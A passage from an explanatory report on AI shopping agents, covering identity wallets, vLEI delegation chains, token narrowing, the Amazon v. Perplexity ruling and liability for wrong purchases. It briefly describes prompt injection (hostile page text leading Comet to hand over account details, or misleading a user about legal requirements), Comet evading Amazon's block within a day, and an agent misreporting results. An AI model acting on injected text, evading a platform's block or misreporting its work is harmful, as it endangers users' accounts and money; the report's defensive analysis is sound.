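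The slow rollout weakens the claim today, but probably not for long. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes the EU's cybersecurity agency as saying that no country had deployed or certified a wallet in early 2026. The Council of the EU published a more encouraging official assessment of 42 digital policy recommendations, in which the wallet was the only area to show "significant progress". Several countries can also build on existing services. iGrant.io's tracker lists nearly 10 million users for Poland's identity app and 41.5 million for SPID, an Italian digital identity that people can use to activate the new wallet. Shops still have little reason to add the wallet to their checkouts until customers ask for it, and banks don't have to accept it for another year.

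The wallet's limited reach outside Europe is a more lasting problem. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein will have wallets under the same law, with an extra year to introduce them, but a shop in Ohio doesn't have to accept one. Shikiar doesn't expect the United States to copy Europe's regulation, though he sees strong central identity schemes emerging in India, Japan, Singapore and Australia. The early figures for Muse came from the United States and Canada, so the largest known group of people using shopping agents is outside Europe, where the best legal proof of a principal is being introduced. Common certification could help a foreign shop read a European credential, but it couldn't give the credential the same legal force in the shop's country.

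Privacy advocates also worry that shops will ask for too much. Selective disclosure lets Ana withhold her date of birth, but it doesn't help if Northside refuses to sell her anything without it. The regulation requires organisations to register the data they intend to request and forbids them to ask for more. The digital rights group epicenter.works, in its comments on a 2024 draft of the wallet's framework, also cites a function for reporting suspicious requests and asking a shop to erase personal data. These protections depend on someone noticing that a request is excessive. Ana might notice if a grocer asked for her full identity document, but hostile text on the shop's page could lead her agent to tell her that the law requires it. The wallet's own screen should therefore show what the shop is asking for and why, with no text from the agent.

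## Companies as buyers: authority passed from firm to employee to agent

An identity wallet can prove Ana's name and age, but not that she may spend her employer's money. Suppose Northside Grocers sends its own agent to buy coffee from a wholesaler, Harbour Coffee. The principal is now a company, which can't approve a purchase with a fingerprint or a tap on a phone. Someone at Northside appointed the agent, and Harbour has to decide whether that person had the authority to do so.

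*The Know-Your-Business Business* (Birch, 2026) divides the proof into three links: the company exists, a properly appointed person has authority to act for it, and that person has authorised this agent to do this task within set limits. Harbour needs all three. Companies also often require one person to prepare a payment and another to approve it, so a single employee's signature may not be enough.

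### The company identifier and its verifiable form

A company's registration number is unique only within its own country. During the 2008 financial crisis, regulators could not easily tell which firms were exposed to which, so the G20 countries and the Financial Stability Board afterwards introduced a global number, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) runs the system. Each LEI leads to a public record of a company's legal name, address, registration and parent companies. The company has to renew this record every year. Birch calls the LEI "a reference you look up, not a proof of anything"; anyone could copy Northside's LEI into an order, for example.

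The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, supplies the proof through a set of verifiable credentials signed by issuers that GLEIF has approved. One credential identifies the company, and another identifies a person with an official role there, such as finance director. Under GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026), a company with enough authorised signers should appoint at least three representatives, and at least two of them must sign for the company credential.

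GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) sets out how Northside's finance director would get the second credential:

1. A Northside representative meets the director in a live video call, without filters or avatars, and checks an identity document. During the call the director's wallet signs a fresh challenge, which ties the person on the screen to the key.
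2. Northside's representatives sign an authorisation that names the director and the role.
3. The credential issuer confirms the role from an official source, such as a business register. If that fails, it can accept notarised or certified company papers, but not documents from Northside's own website.
4. The credential issuer holds its own live call with the director, and two of its staff sign the credential.

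GLEIF then publishes the director's name and role on Northside's public page. If the director leaves or changes jobs, Northside must revoke the credential. A purchasing manager's role probably isn't listed in any register, but the manager could get a different credential meant for functional roles.

This thoroughly checks the director's identity but not Northside's conduct. GLEIF states in its rules that a valid credential doesn't mean the company is honest or safe to deal with.

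### From finance director to payment

GLEIF's working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes adding an AI agent to the end of this chain. An officer would sign an Agent Mandate Credential for the agent's identifier, listing what the agent may do, its transaction limits, whom it may pay and how long these permissions last. GLEIF argues that companies can control an agent's permissions without first agreeing on what makes it the same agent after its model or tools change.

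The paper's first pilot concept is paying suppliers. If Northside owed Harbour $1,800 for coffee, the payment would go roughly like this:

1. Northside's finance director signs a credential that lets a payment agent pay approved suppliers up to $2,000 per invoice until the end of the month.
2. Harbour's invoice arrives. The agent compares it with Northside's purchase order and confirms that the coffee was delivered.
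3. The agent drafts the payment and sends it to Northside's payment company with the chain of credentials, from the company to the director to the agent.
4. The payment company verifies the chain, checks that nobody has revoked any part of it, and confirms that $1,800 is within the limit.
5. A separate program, called a policy engine, applies rules that change too often to write into a credential. It might check Harbour against today's sanctions list and the payment against what remains of the month's budget.
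6. The payment company pays Harbour, and the system keeps a signed record.

The agent never holds Northside's banking password. The payment company keeps the means of payment and uses the credentials only to decide whether the agent may ask for it.

Much of the upper part of this chain exists, and the lower part doesn't:

| Part of the chain | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| LEI for the company | In use, with over 3.1 million active |
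| Verifiable credentials for the company and its officers | Rules in force, and GLEIF added six approved credential issuers in 2025 |
| Agent Mandate Credential | Proposal without an agreed format |
| Standard way for a payment company to receive and check the chain | Not yet defined |

GLEIF's working paper is also inconsistent about what the new credential contains. The main text describes it as the agent's identity credential and puts permissions in a second, linked credential, while an annex puts the permissions in the new credential itself. GLEIF also hasn't settled who should run the policy engine. Its five candidates include the buyer's bank, which already checks sanctions, and the buyer itself, which would keep the most control but would need staff to run the engine.

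Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* reports on a trial with the Bank for International Settlements. GLEIF says reusable company credentials could reduce repeated identity checks. The trial supports the links for companies and their staff, but not the proposed link to an agent. Hood (2026) proposes another way to tie agents to vLEI role credentials in *AGTP-LEI*, an individual's draft for the IETF. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are competing to set the authorisation rules for agents that pay business invoices. GLEIF's credential may therefore enter a market that already has others.

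### Each link may only narrow the authority

An agent may hand part of a job to another agent. GLEIF leaves such handovers out of its pilot and has not decided whether an Agent Mandate Credential should allow them. AP2 doesn't cover them either. Suppose Northside's purchasing manager uses a general buying agent, which passes the coffee order to a specialist:

```
LINK 1   from       Northside Grocers
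         to         purchasing manager
         limit      $10,000
         suppliers  any food or drink wholesaler
         expires    31 December

LINK 2   from       purchasing manager
         to         buying agent
         limit      $2,000
         suppliers  Harbour Coffee, Dale Tea
         expires    18 December

LINK 3   from       buying agent
         to         coffee agent
         limit      $500
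         suppliers  Harbour Coffee
         expires    11 December
```

The party named after "from" signs each link, and the link includes the public key of the party named after "to". Every link has to meet the same conditions:

`new limit ≤ old limit`

`new suppliers ⊆ old suppliers`

`new expiry ≤ old expiry`

The symbol ⊆ means that every supplier on the new list must also be allowed by the old one. The buying agent can let the coffee agent spend $500 or its own full $2,000, but not $2,500. If it signed a link for $2,500, Harbour should reject the order even though the signature would be genuine.

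When the coffee agent orders $420 of beans, Harbour checks the chain from the bottom up. It checks the order's signature against the coffee agent's key in link 3, then the signature on link 3 against the buying agent's key in link 2, and continues up to Northside's key, which it can verify through the company's vLEI. At each link it also compares the limits with those above and checks whether the link has been revoked. Finally, it confirms that link 3 permits an order of $420 of coffee from Harbour.

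*Mandato* (2026), a design for signed mandates, applies the same principle to other terms. When an agent passes authority on, it may add conditions but may not drop any. If the manager has to confirm every order, the buying agent can't appoint a helper that orders without confirmation. Northside can also cap the length of the chain. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a depth of zero forbids any further delegation and a depth of one allows one more handover.

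A system needs to narrow permissions as they are passed on, as well as record who acted for whom. OAuth can already record a series of acting parties, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that it doesn't compute a smaller permission at each step. Designs that do so are still new, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

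In *NostrAgent* (2026), an empty list of resources means "no restriction", and the verifier compares each link only with the one directly above. If the manager left the supplier list in link 2 blank, the link would pass, because an empty list is a subset of every list. The buying agent could then name any supplier in link 3, including a furniture shop. A safer verifier checks the order against every link in the chain, so the restriction to food and drink in link 1 still applies.

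Even perfect narrowing doesn't cap total spending. The manager could sign six links of $2,000 each for six agents. Each link is below the $10,000 limit, so every chain passes, yet together the agents can spend $12,000. As with Ana's two grocers, the remedy is a running total kept by someone other than the agents.

### When someone withdraws a middle link

Suppose the manager learns that hostile text has hijacked the buying agent, and revokes link 2. Link 3 then fails too, although nobody has revoked it, because the coffee agent's authority no longer leads back to Northside. The hijacked agent therefore can't keep buying through helpers it appointed earlier. Link 1 remains valid, so the manager can appoint a replacement the same afternoon.

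The same rule causes trouble when an employee changes jobs. If the finance director had signed credentials for ten agents and then left the role, Northside would have to revoke the director's credential, which could stop all ten agents at once. To prevent this, a successor would need to sign new credentials before the director's was revoked. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a design called VERA, in which an agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authority remains. The ten agents could then keep working if a deputy had also signed for them. But anyone trying to stop a hijacked agent would have to find and revoke every chain of authority that leads to it.

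Harbour learns of a withdrawal only if it checks. Under *AGENTCAP* (2026), a verifier rechecks every link for each request instead of relying on earlier results. That is the safest rule, but it can be slow. GLEIF estimates that verifying a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond if the verifier has stored the keys and revocation records, and several seconds if it has to fetch them all. It puts everyday consumer orders in the United States at roughly 28 million a day. Verifying that many would take less than one server with stored records, but thousands if the records were fetched each time. Harbour gets only one order a week from Northside, so it can easily wait a few seconds for the check.

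A withdrawal at the top takes much longer to have its full effect. If GLEIF ends a credential issuer's approval, the company and officer credentials from that issuer can remain valid for up to 90 days. This gives honest companies time to find another issuer, but a supplier that has heard why the approval ended might want to stop accepting those credentials sooner.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

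Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol, published in March 2026, is a working design for the handovers that GLEIF leaves open. For a single step it uses an ordinary signed web token. For longer chains it uses Biscuit, an existing token format to which each holder can add a signed block without contacting the original signer. Northside's token would have up to four blocks:

- The first, from Northside, sets the $10,000 limit, the expiry time and the number of further handovers it allows.
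- The second names the buying agent and reduces the limit to $2,000.
- The third does the same for the coffee agent and $500.
- An optional last block records the result and the cost.

Every handover must include a reason, such as "weekly coffee order", so that an auditor can follow what happened. The agent that did the work signs the last block, so a dishonest agent can misreport the result unless someone else checks it and signs too.

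Prakash found that each handover adds 340 to 380 bytes to a token. A token with two handovers, like Northside's, took 0.25 milliseconds to verify in the Python program and 0.40 in the Rust one. When one agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash passed a task to another, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%. Prakash ran that test ten times on one machine.

Prakash also made 600 attempts to get past the checks, 100 of each of six kinds, and compared the protocol with an ordinary signed token:

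| Attempt | Agent Identity Protocol | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Use a tool outside the permission | Rejected | Rejected |
| Hand authority on more often than allowed | Rejected | Accepted |
| Use an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Check a token against the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Hand authority on without giving a reason | Rejected | Accepted |
| Alter the token | Rejected | Rejected |

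In a separate set of 100 tests, the programs rejected every block that would have added tools, raised the budget or extended the expiry. These results show that the code enforces its own rules, but they are weaker evidence of security in use, because running a fixed check 100 times shows little more than running it once. Also, the two attempts that ordinary tokens accepted broke rules that those tokens don't have. None of the 600 attempts involved a stolen key or a hijacked agent that ordered within its limit.

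As with Ana's signed limit, the budget in the token stays the same after each purchase. Harbour's check would accept two $400 orders on the same $500 token, because Prakash leaves tracking the total spent to the software that runs the agents.

The reference programs don't check for revocation either. Prakash relies instead on tokens that last less than an hour, so Northside would have to sign a new first block every hour. In practice a server would do the signing, so the firm would be trusting an automated key with its full $10,000.

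### Whether the whole chain is worth having

Harbour gains the most from a complete chain when it doesn't know the buyer. If a grocer in another country sent an agent with a $50,000 order, Harbour could check within seconds that the company exists, which officer appointed the agent and whether the order is within bounds. Today it would probably have to phone someone or ask for documents it couldn't easily verify.

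Most companies can't offer such proof. There are just over 3 million LEIs, according to Birch, while one commercial database tracks more than 625 million businesses, so about one business in 200 has an LEI. Most of those businesses have one because regulation requires it. Records also go out of date, and GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026) gives an overall renewal rate of only 57.1%. Two rounds of video calls and an annual renewal are a lot of work for a small café that wants software to order its milk.

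The chain also depends on the accuracy of the register at the top. If a fraudster gets a false director into a business register that doesn't check, the credential issuer can follow every rule and still certify the wrong person. Other schemes depend on registers similarly. Britain's planned Digital Company ID is a reusable identity for businesses, and Birch argues that its value for agents will depend on whether it connects to the verified people in the country's company register and to the vLEI. The proposed European Business Wallet could hold LEIs and tax numbers, but businesses would not have to use it.

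Passing authority down this way also discloses how the company works. With Prakash's token, Harbour would receive all the blocks and learn that Northside's manager controls $10,000 and that the coffee agent may spend $500. A supplier could use those figures to decide what to charge. A public list of officers who can appoint payment agents would also help criminals choose whom to impersonate. GLEIF suggests cryptographic proofs that a limit is high enough without revealing the limit, but has not yet built them into the proposed credential.

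A regular supplier can manage without any of this. Northside already has an account at Harbour, so it could register the coffee agent's public key there once, with a limit of $500 a week. Harbour would track the agent's spending itself, and Northside could cancel the agent's access through the same account.

Northside could keep the middle of the chain private from suppliers it uses less often. Its purchasing system would check the manager's and the buying agent's limits, then sign a single credential that lets the coffee agent spend $500 at Harbour. Harbour would see the company and the $500 limit, but not the manager or the buying agent. It would have to trust Northside to have applied its internal limits, but those limits protect only Northside's money. Because every request would go through the purchasing system, that system could also stop six agents with $2,000 each from spending $12,000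 in total.

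## Amazon v. Perplexity: must a shopping agent say what it is?

A shop can check an agent's credentials only if the agent presents them, and a company has good reason to withhold them if it expects the shop to turn its agent away. Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, did not tell Amazon when its agent was shopping in Amazon's store. Amazon objected, blocked the agent and then sued. The case led to the first federal appeals court ruling on how the main US anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

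### Amazon's demand and Perplexity's refusal

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), written by Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's account of how the dispute began with an earlier Perplexity product. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' Amazon orders through a few accounts it managed itself, which could make returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms.

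The next year Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant, which shopped through customers' own Amazon accounts. In early August 2025 Amazon told Perplexity that its conditions of use required agents to identify themselves. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the Assistant. Within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version of Comet that got past the block. On 31 October Kaba formally demanded that Comet's agent identify itself in the store and that Perplexity respect whatever Amazon then decided about it.

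Browsers identify themselves with a user-agent string, a line of text they send with each request. Comet sent the same string as Google's Chrome. Amazon wanted Comet to send a different string whenever the Assistant was active, and openly said this would let Amazon block the Assistant, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026).

Sending another browser's string is less unusual than it sounds. Chrome's own string contains the names of two rivals' software, as Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains:

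`Mozilla/5.0 ... AppleWebKit/537.36 ... Chrome/149.0.0.0 Safari/537.36`

Many websites disable features for browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers copy the user-agent strings of established ones. Vivaldi and Brave, two smaller browsers built on the same code as Chrome, do much the same as Comet. But this is a weaker excuse for the agent than for the browser, because Comet could have sent Chrome's string while a person was browsing and a different one while the Assistant was working.

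Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported. Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. Perplexity replied that it kept users' login details on their own machines, and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads", according to Insurance Journal (2025).

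On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. Customers had given the Assistant permission to use their accounts, but in her view Perplexity needed Amazon's permission too. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected.

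The injunction never took effect. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, suspended it that month while considering Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

### How Comet shops

The appeal depended on which computers communicate with Amazon. Suppose Ana asks Comet to buy coffee there:

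1. Comet runs on Ana's laptop and is signed in to her Amazon account. It fetches a page from Amazon, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers with Ana's request.
3. The servers work out the next move and send back an instruction, such as opening the page for a particular bag of coffee.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in Ana's browser, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.

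The cycle repeats until the order is complete. Perplexity's servers decide each move but never contact Amazon, which receives requests only from Ana's laptop.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to the autofill feature that enters a shopper's address in a form, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). Amazon answered that the Assistant takes its directions from Perplexity's servers. At the June hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping would stop without the connection to Perplexity, so the user could not be the only one accessing the store.

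### Why the court said the user accesses Amazon

On 4 August three judges unanimously set the injunction aside. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the judges first had to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers.

The judges took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that defined it as entering a computer system or part of one. "Whoever" means a person or a company, and the Assistant is neither. The judges called it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity is a company, but its servers had not communicated with Amazon's, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's system. So the user was the one who had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Because Perplexity had probably not accessed anything, the judges did not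 need to decide whether it had permission.

Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges distinguished that case because the 2016 panel had focused on permission and largely assumed access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that Power Ventures' own systems had also caused messages to be sent on Facebook directly, without going through a user's computer.

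The judges also doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution. The federal law is a criminal statute as well as a basis for private lawsuits, so if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, the customers who had asked it to shop there might be criminally liable for helping. Courts read ambiguities in criminal statutes in favour of the accused. The judges reached the same result under California's law, which defines access more broadly but still depends on who is doing the accessing.

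Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, but the judges thought customers would blame the tool they had chosen. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports their view that barring the Assistant would leave shoppers with fewer options and "needlessly limit development" of a new technology.

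The ruling fits the text of the law, but the route a request takes doesn't reliably show who controls it. As Educated Guesswork points out, Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's laptop, and the Assistant would then keep shopping without a connection to Perplexity. The user would still be in charge, and Amazon would probably object just as much. Conversely, a company could send commands to a user's browser that the user never asked for. The company would then be in charge, even though every request would still come from the user's machine.

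### What the court left open

The judges kept the decision narrow. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They did not rule on whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and they noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The appeal also concerned only a temporary order, so the judges assessed Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far and did not decide the whole case.

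They did not rule on whether an agent must identify itself. If Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, hiding the Assistant could not make Perplexity liable under this law, but it might still break a contract.

The court also left open a different result if a provider had more control over its agent or if the provider's servers contacted the shop directly. An agent that orders groceries while Ana's laptop is closed probably runs on its provider's servers, which send requests straight to Northside, so the main reason Perplexity succeeded would not apply. If Northside had told the provider to stay away, the provider could face the claim that Perplexity has so far escaped.

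Wilson Sonsini advises agent providers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their tools use. This is sensible legal advice, but it favours the design that gives a shop the least information about the agent. When an agent works inside Ana's browser and uses her login, its requests look like hers. An agent on a provider's server is easier to tell apart from a customer and to give its own key, but the provider takes more legal risk if the shop objects.

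### From hacking law to contract law

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how its own servers behaved. This is only an allegation, but the ruling depended heavily on the servers' behavior. If the trial court found that they had contacted Amazon directly, the hacking claim could be revived.

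LinkedIn has won a similar dispute under contract law. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a data company, had not broken the federal hacking law by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. The trial court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

A shop may have trouble enforcing its terms against an agent provider, because the customer has agreed to them but the provider may not have. Amazon could try to show that Perplexity also accepted its terms, perhaps when Perplexity ran its own Amazon accounts in 2024. Amazon could also argue that Perplexity wrongly induced customers to break their agreements. Wilson Sonsini lists this claim, known as tortious interference, among those still available.

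Amazon could enforce the terms against customers themselves. It began blocking Meta's Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Closing accounts would be far more practical than suing millions of shoppers, and a shopper could lose years of order history for using a tool whose legal status she had no reason to investigate.

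### The case for disclosure

A shop has good reasons to want to know when software is using a customer's account, including the risk of prompt injection. Brave, the browser company, showed that when a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, hostile text on the page could lead the agent to hand over the user's Perplexity account and email. If a shop knows an agent is placing an order, it can ask the customer to confirm a new delivery address, and it can investigate a suspicious purchase without first working out whether a person made it.

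Amazon also argues that a business should be able to choose its intermediaries. Its spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying such an app should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The analogy fits Perplexity's old service, which bought through its own accounts, much better than it fits Comet, which acts in the customer's existing account.

The appeals court considered Amazon's evidence of cybersecurity risk limited. Educated Guesswork accepts that hijacked agents could make purchases or write fake reviews, but notes that ordinary browser flaws allow attacks at least as bad. It questions whether Amazon worries about every browser maker with weak security.

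### The case for the shopper's choice of tools

A browser works for the person using it, and people already use browsers to block advertisements, translate pages or have text read aloud without asking each website. Educated Guesswork regards an agent as another such feature. Executives have assistants who shop for them, and software could do similar work for people who can't afford an assistant. If a shop could decide which software its customers use, it could also ban ad blockers and sue the companies that make them.

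Amazon's commercial interests strengthen this argument. Many of its search results are products that sellers have paid to promote, and an agent can ignore them. Amazon also has its own shopping assistants, including Rufus and Buy For Me, as Insurance Journal noted. Ana might reasonably prefer an agent that ranks coffee by price to one run by the company that sells the ads.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organization, led a group including Mozilla that supported Perplexity in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). According to EFF, the judges credited the group with the clearest description of how the system works.

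Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, expects no easy answer. In comments on McCarthy's article, he warns that people may face serious liability for ordinary browsing if websites can enforce every restriction in their terms, but that without this power, websites would lose a way to keep out hostile software.

Much of the conflict comes from treating whether an agent must identify itself and whether a shop must admit it as one question. The security argument supports requiring agents to identify themselves, since a shop can't adjust its checks for an agent it doesn't know about. It gives much less support to letting shops exclude every outside agent, including well-behaved ones that customers have chosen. A rule that required disclosure but let shops refuse agents only for reasons such as fraud or excessive traffic would give each side most of what it says it wants. The Ninth Circuit had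 no such rule to apply, and a shop that promotes its own agent would have little reason to adopt one voluntarily.

### What the ruling means for credentials

The signed requests that Visa and Mastercard check are harder to fake than a user-agent string, but they identify only agents that choose to sign. After the ruling, pressure to sign has to come from contracts, technical measures and incentives.

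Technical measures to block shopping agents work to some extent. Amazon detected and blocked Muse, which Amazon says doesn't identify itself while browsing, but the block on Comet lasted less than a day. A shop that relies on detection has to update its methods whenever a provider changes its software, and may turn away human customers by mistake.

Incentives may work better for shops that want agents' business. Northside could let agents that sign their requests skip its bot checks, see accurate stock levels and reserve a delivery slot. Signing would then save Ana's agent time.

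The ruling also makes it more important for credentials to identify the principal as well as the agent. A token that names both, like the one the OpenID Foundation paper describes, would let the shop suspend the agent and leave Ana's account open. It would also help Ana show which orders she placed herself. However, being the one who accessed the store doesn't determine whether she must pay for an order she didn't want.

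## When the agent buys the wrong thing: who pays

Ana's card statement shows $95 for forty tins of anchovies from Northside, which she did not want. Whether she has to pay for them depends partly on how the order came about. Here are four possibilities:

- *A misreading.* Ana asked for four tins, and her agent ordered forty.
- *A misleading page.* Northside falsely stated on its website that it had stopped selling single tins, so the agent bought a case of forty.
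- *A stolen key.* A thief copied the agent's private key, used it to obtain a payment token, and had the tins sent to another address.
- *A broken limit.* Ana had capped each order at $80, but a fault in the agent provider's software let the $95 order through.

The law treats the sale and the payment separately. Ana may owe Northside the price under a contract, whether or not her bank has to return the money. She may also have a claim against her agent provider.

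### Whether the order binds Ana

American law accepted contracts made by software long before buying agents existed. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act's term "electronic agent" covers any program that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under *Section 14* of the Massachusetts version, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. So Ana can't get out of the order just by showing that she never saw the basket.

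The act's drafters regarded such a program as a tool and held its user responsible for the results. But they also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts free to adapt the definition. A court could therefore treat a language model differently from a vending machine, but it would start from the position that the agent's order is Ana's.

Agency law gives more protection to people who send a human. If Ana sent a neighbour for four tins, he would have actual authority to buy four. He would have apparent authority to buy forty only if Ana had given Northside reason to believe he could, for example by letting him place large orders on her account for years. Without either kind of authority, the order wouldn't bind Ana, and Northside could recover its loss from the neighbour.

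Software can't be a legal agent as the neighbour can, because a legal agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, owes that person loyalty, and answers in court for exceeding its authority. Treating a program as a tool makes contracts easy to form, but it leaves out the limits on authority that protect a principal. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) notes that many scholars are now trying to extend those limits to AI. If a court did so, Ana's $80 cap wouldn't help her against Northside unless Northside could see it. AP2 is designed to hide the cap from shops, so Northside would have no reason to doubt a $95 order.

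The act's rule on errors, section 10, doesn't fit the misreading well. It lets a person undo a mistake they made while dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 40 instead of 4 on a site that gives no chance to correct it, but here Ana's own program made the mistake. Section 10 also protects someone who follows an agreed security procedure when the other side skips it and so misses an error. If Ana's mandate listed four tins and Northside accepted an order for forty without making the agreed check against it, she might be able to undo the order.

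An older rule of contract law excuses some mistakes if the other side knew or should have known about them. The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting, which Busch expects to influence the EU's model contract terms, includes an optional version for software. Under that version, a shop can't rely on an order if it knew or should have known that the buyer could not reasonably have expected the order. A grocer who knew Ana might have queried forty tins, but an automated checkout will question odd quantities only if Northside programs it to.

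If Northside lied on its website, Ana can usually cancel the resulting contract if she can prove what the page contained and that her agent relied on it. The law is less certain when no human read the lie, but a court would probably treat deceiving Ana's tool as deceiving Ana. The thief's order doesn't bind her, because under section 9 an electronic record counts as a person's only if it was that person's act. Northside could still offer the valid signature as evidence that the order was hers.

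In Europe, national law decides whether a contract exists, and Busch lists the validity of contracts made through AI agents among the most urgent gaps. But consumers there can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so Ana could send the tinned anchovies back and lose only the return postage. The right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly, such as forty cabbages.

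Another European rule could free her from the order altogether. Under Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive, a shop must get the consumer to "explicitly acknowledge" the obligation to pay, usually with a labelled button, or the order does not bind her. Busch says it is unclear whether an agent can give this acknowledgement for her. If it can't, customers could refuse to pay for anything an agent bought unattended, and few shops would accept such orders.

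### Debit cards and access that Ana handed over

Regulation E governs debit card payments in the United States. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) defines a payment as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes payments by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or code, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the limits she set.

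Lawyers disagree about how far this settles the matter for AI. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls disputes between a user and a bank largely settled, because users who share their credentials with a person or an AI are liable for the resulting payments unless the bank had notice of a revocation or broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) considers it uncertain how existing protections apply to agent payments. One reason for doubt is that Regulation E defines "person" as a human or an organisation, and software is neither.

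That doubt probably makes no difference for the misreading and the broken limit, because the bank can treat the payment as authorised either way. If the relevant person is the agent provider, Ana gave that company access to her account. If the software is only Ana's tool, she started the payment herself. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* makes the same complaint from the payment industry's side, that the rule has no category for an agent that was told to buy something cheap and bought something expensive.

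Ana has a better argument if hostile text makes her agent send money straight to an attacker. The commentary treats a payment as unauthorised if someone got the card or code by fraud or robbery. She could argue that the attacker took control of her access in much the same way, and that the attacker, not Ana, started the payment. Regulators have not yet said whether they agree. Her argument is weaker if a shop merely persuades the agent to buy a larger case, because that is much less like robbery.

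The stolen key is the clearest case, because Ana never gave the thief access. She would lose at most $50 if she reported the theft within two business days of learning about it, and at most $500 if she reported it later. If she let 60 days pass after the statement that showed the payment, she could lose everything the thief took after those 60 days. In court, the bank has to prove that a payment was authorised.

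The outcome may also depend on who held the $80 limit. If only the agent provider knew about it, the bank can say that Ana let the provider make payments and never objected. If the card issuer had attached the limit to the agent's payment token, Ana could argue that the issuer had notice from the start to refuse anything larger. This argument is untested, because the commentary covers consumers who withdraw permission and not limits set in advance, but it is another reason to keep spending limits at the card issuer.

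### Credit cards

Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Its test of authority is broader than the one for debit cards. A payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, so what Northside could reasonably believe matters here too.

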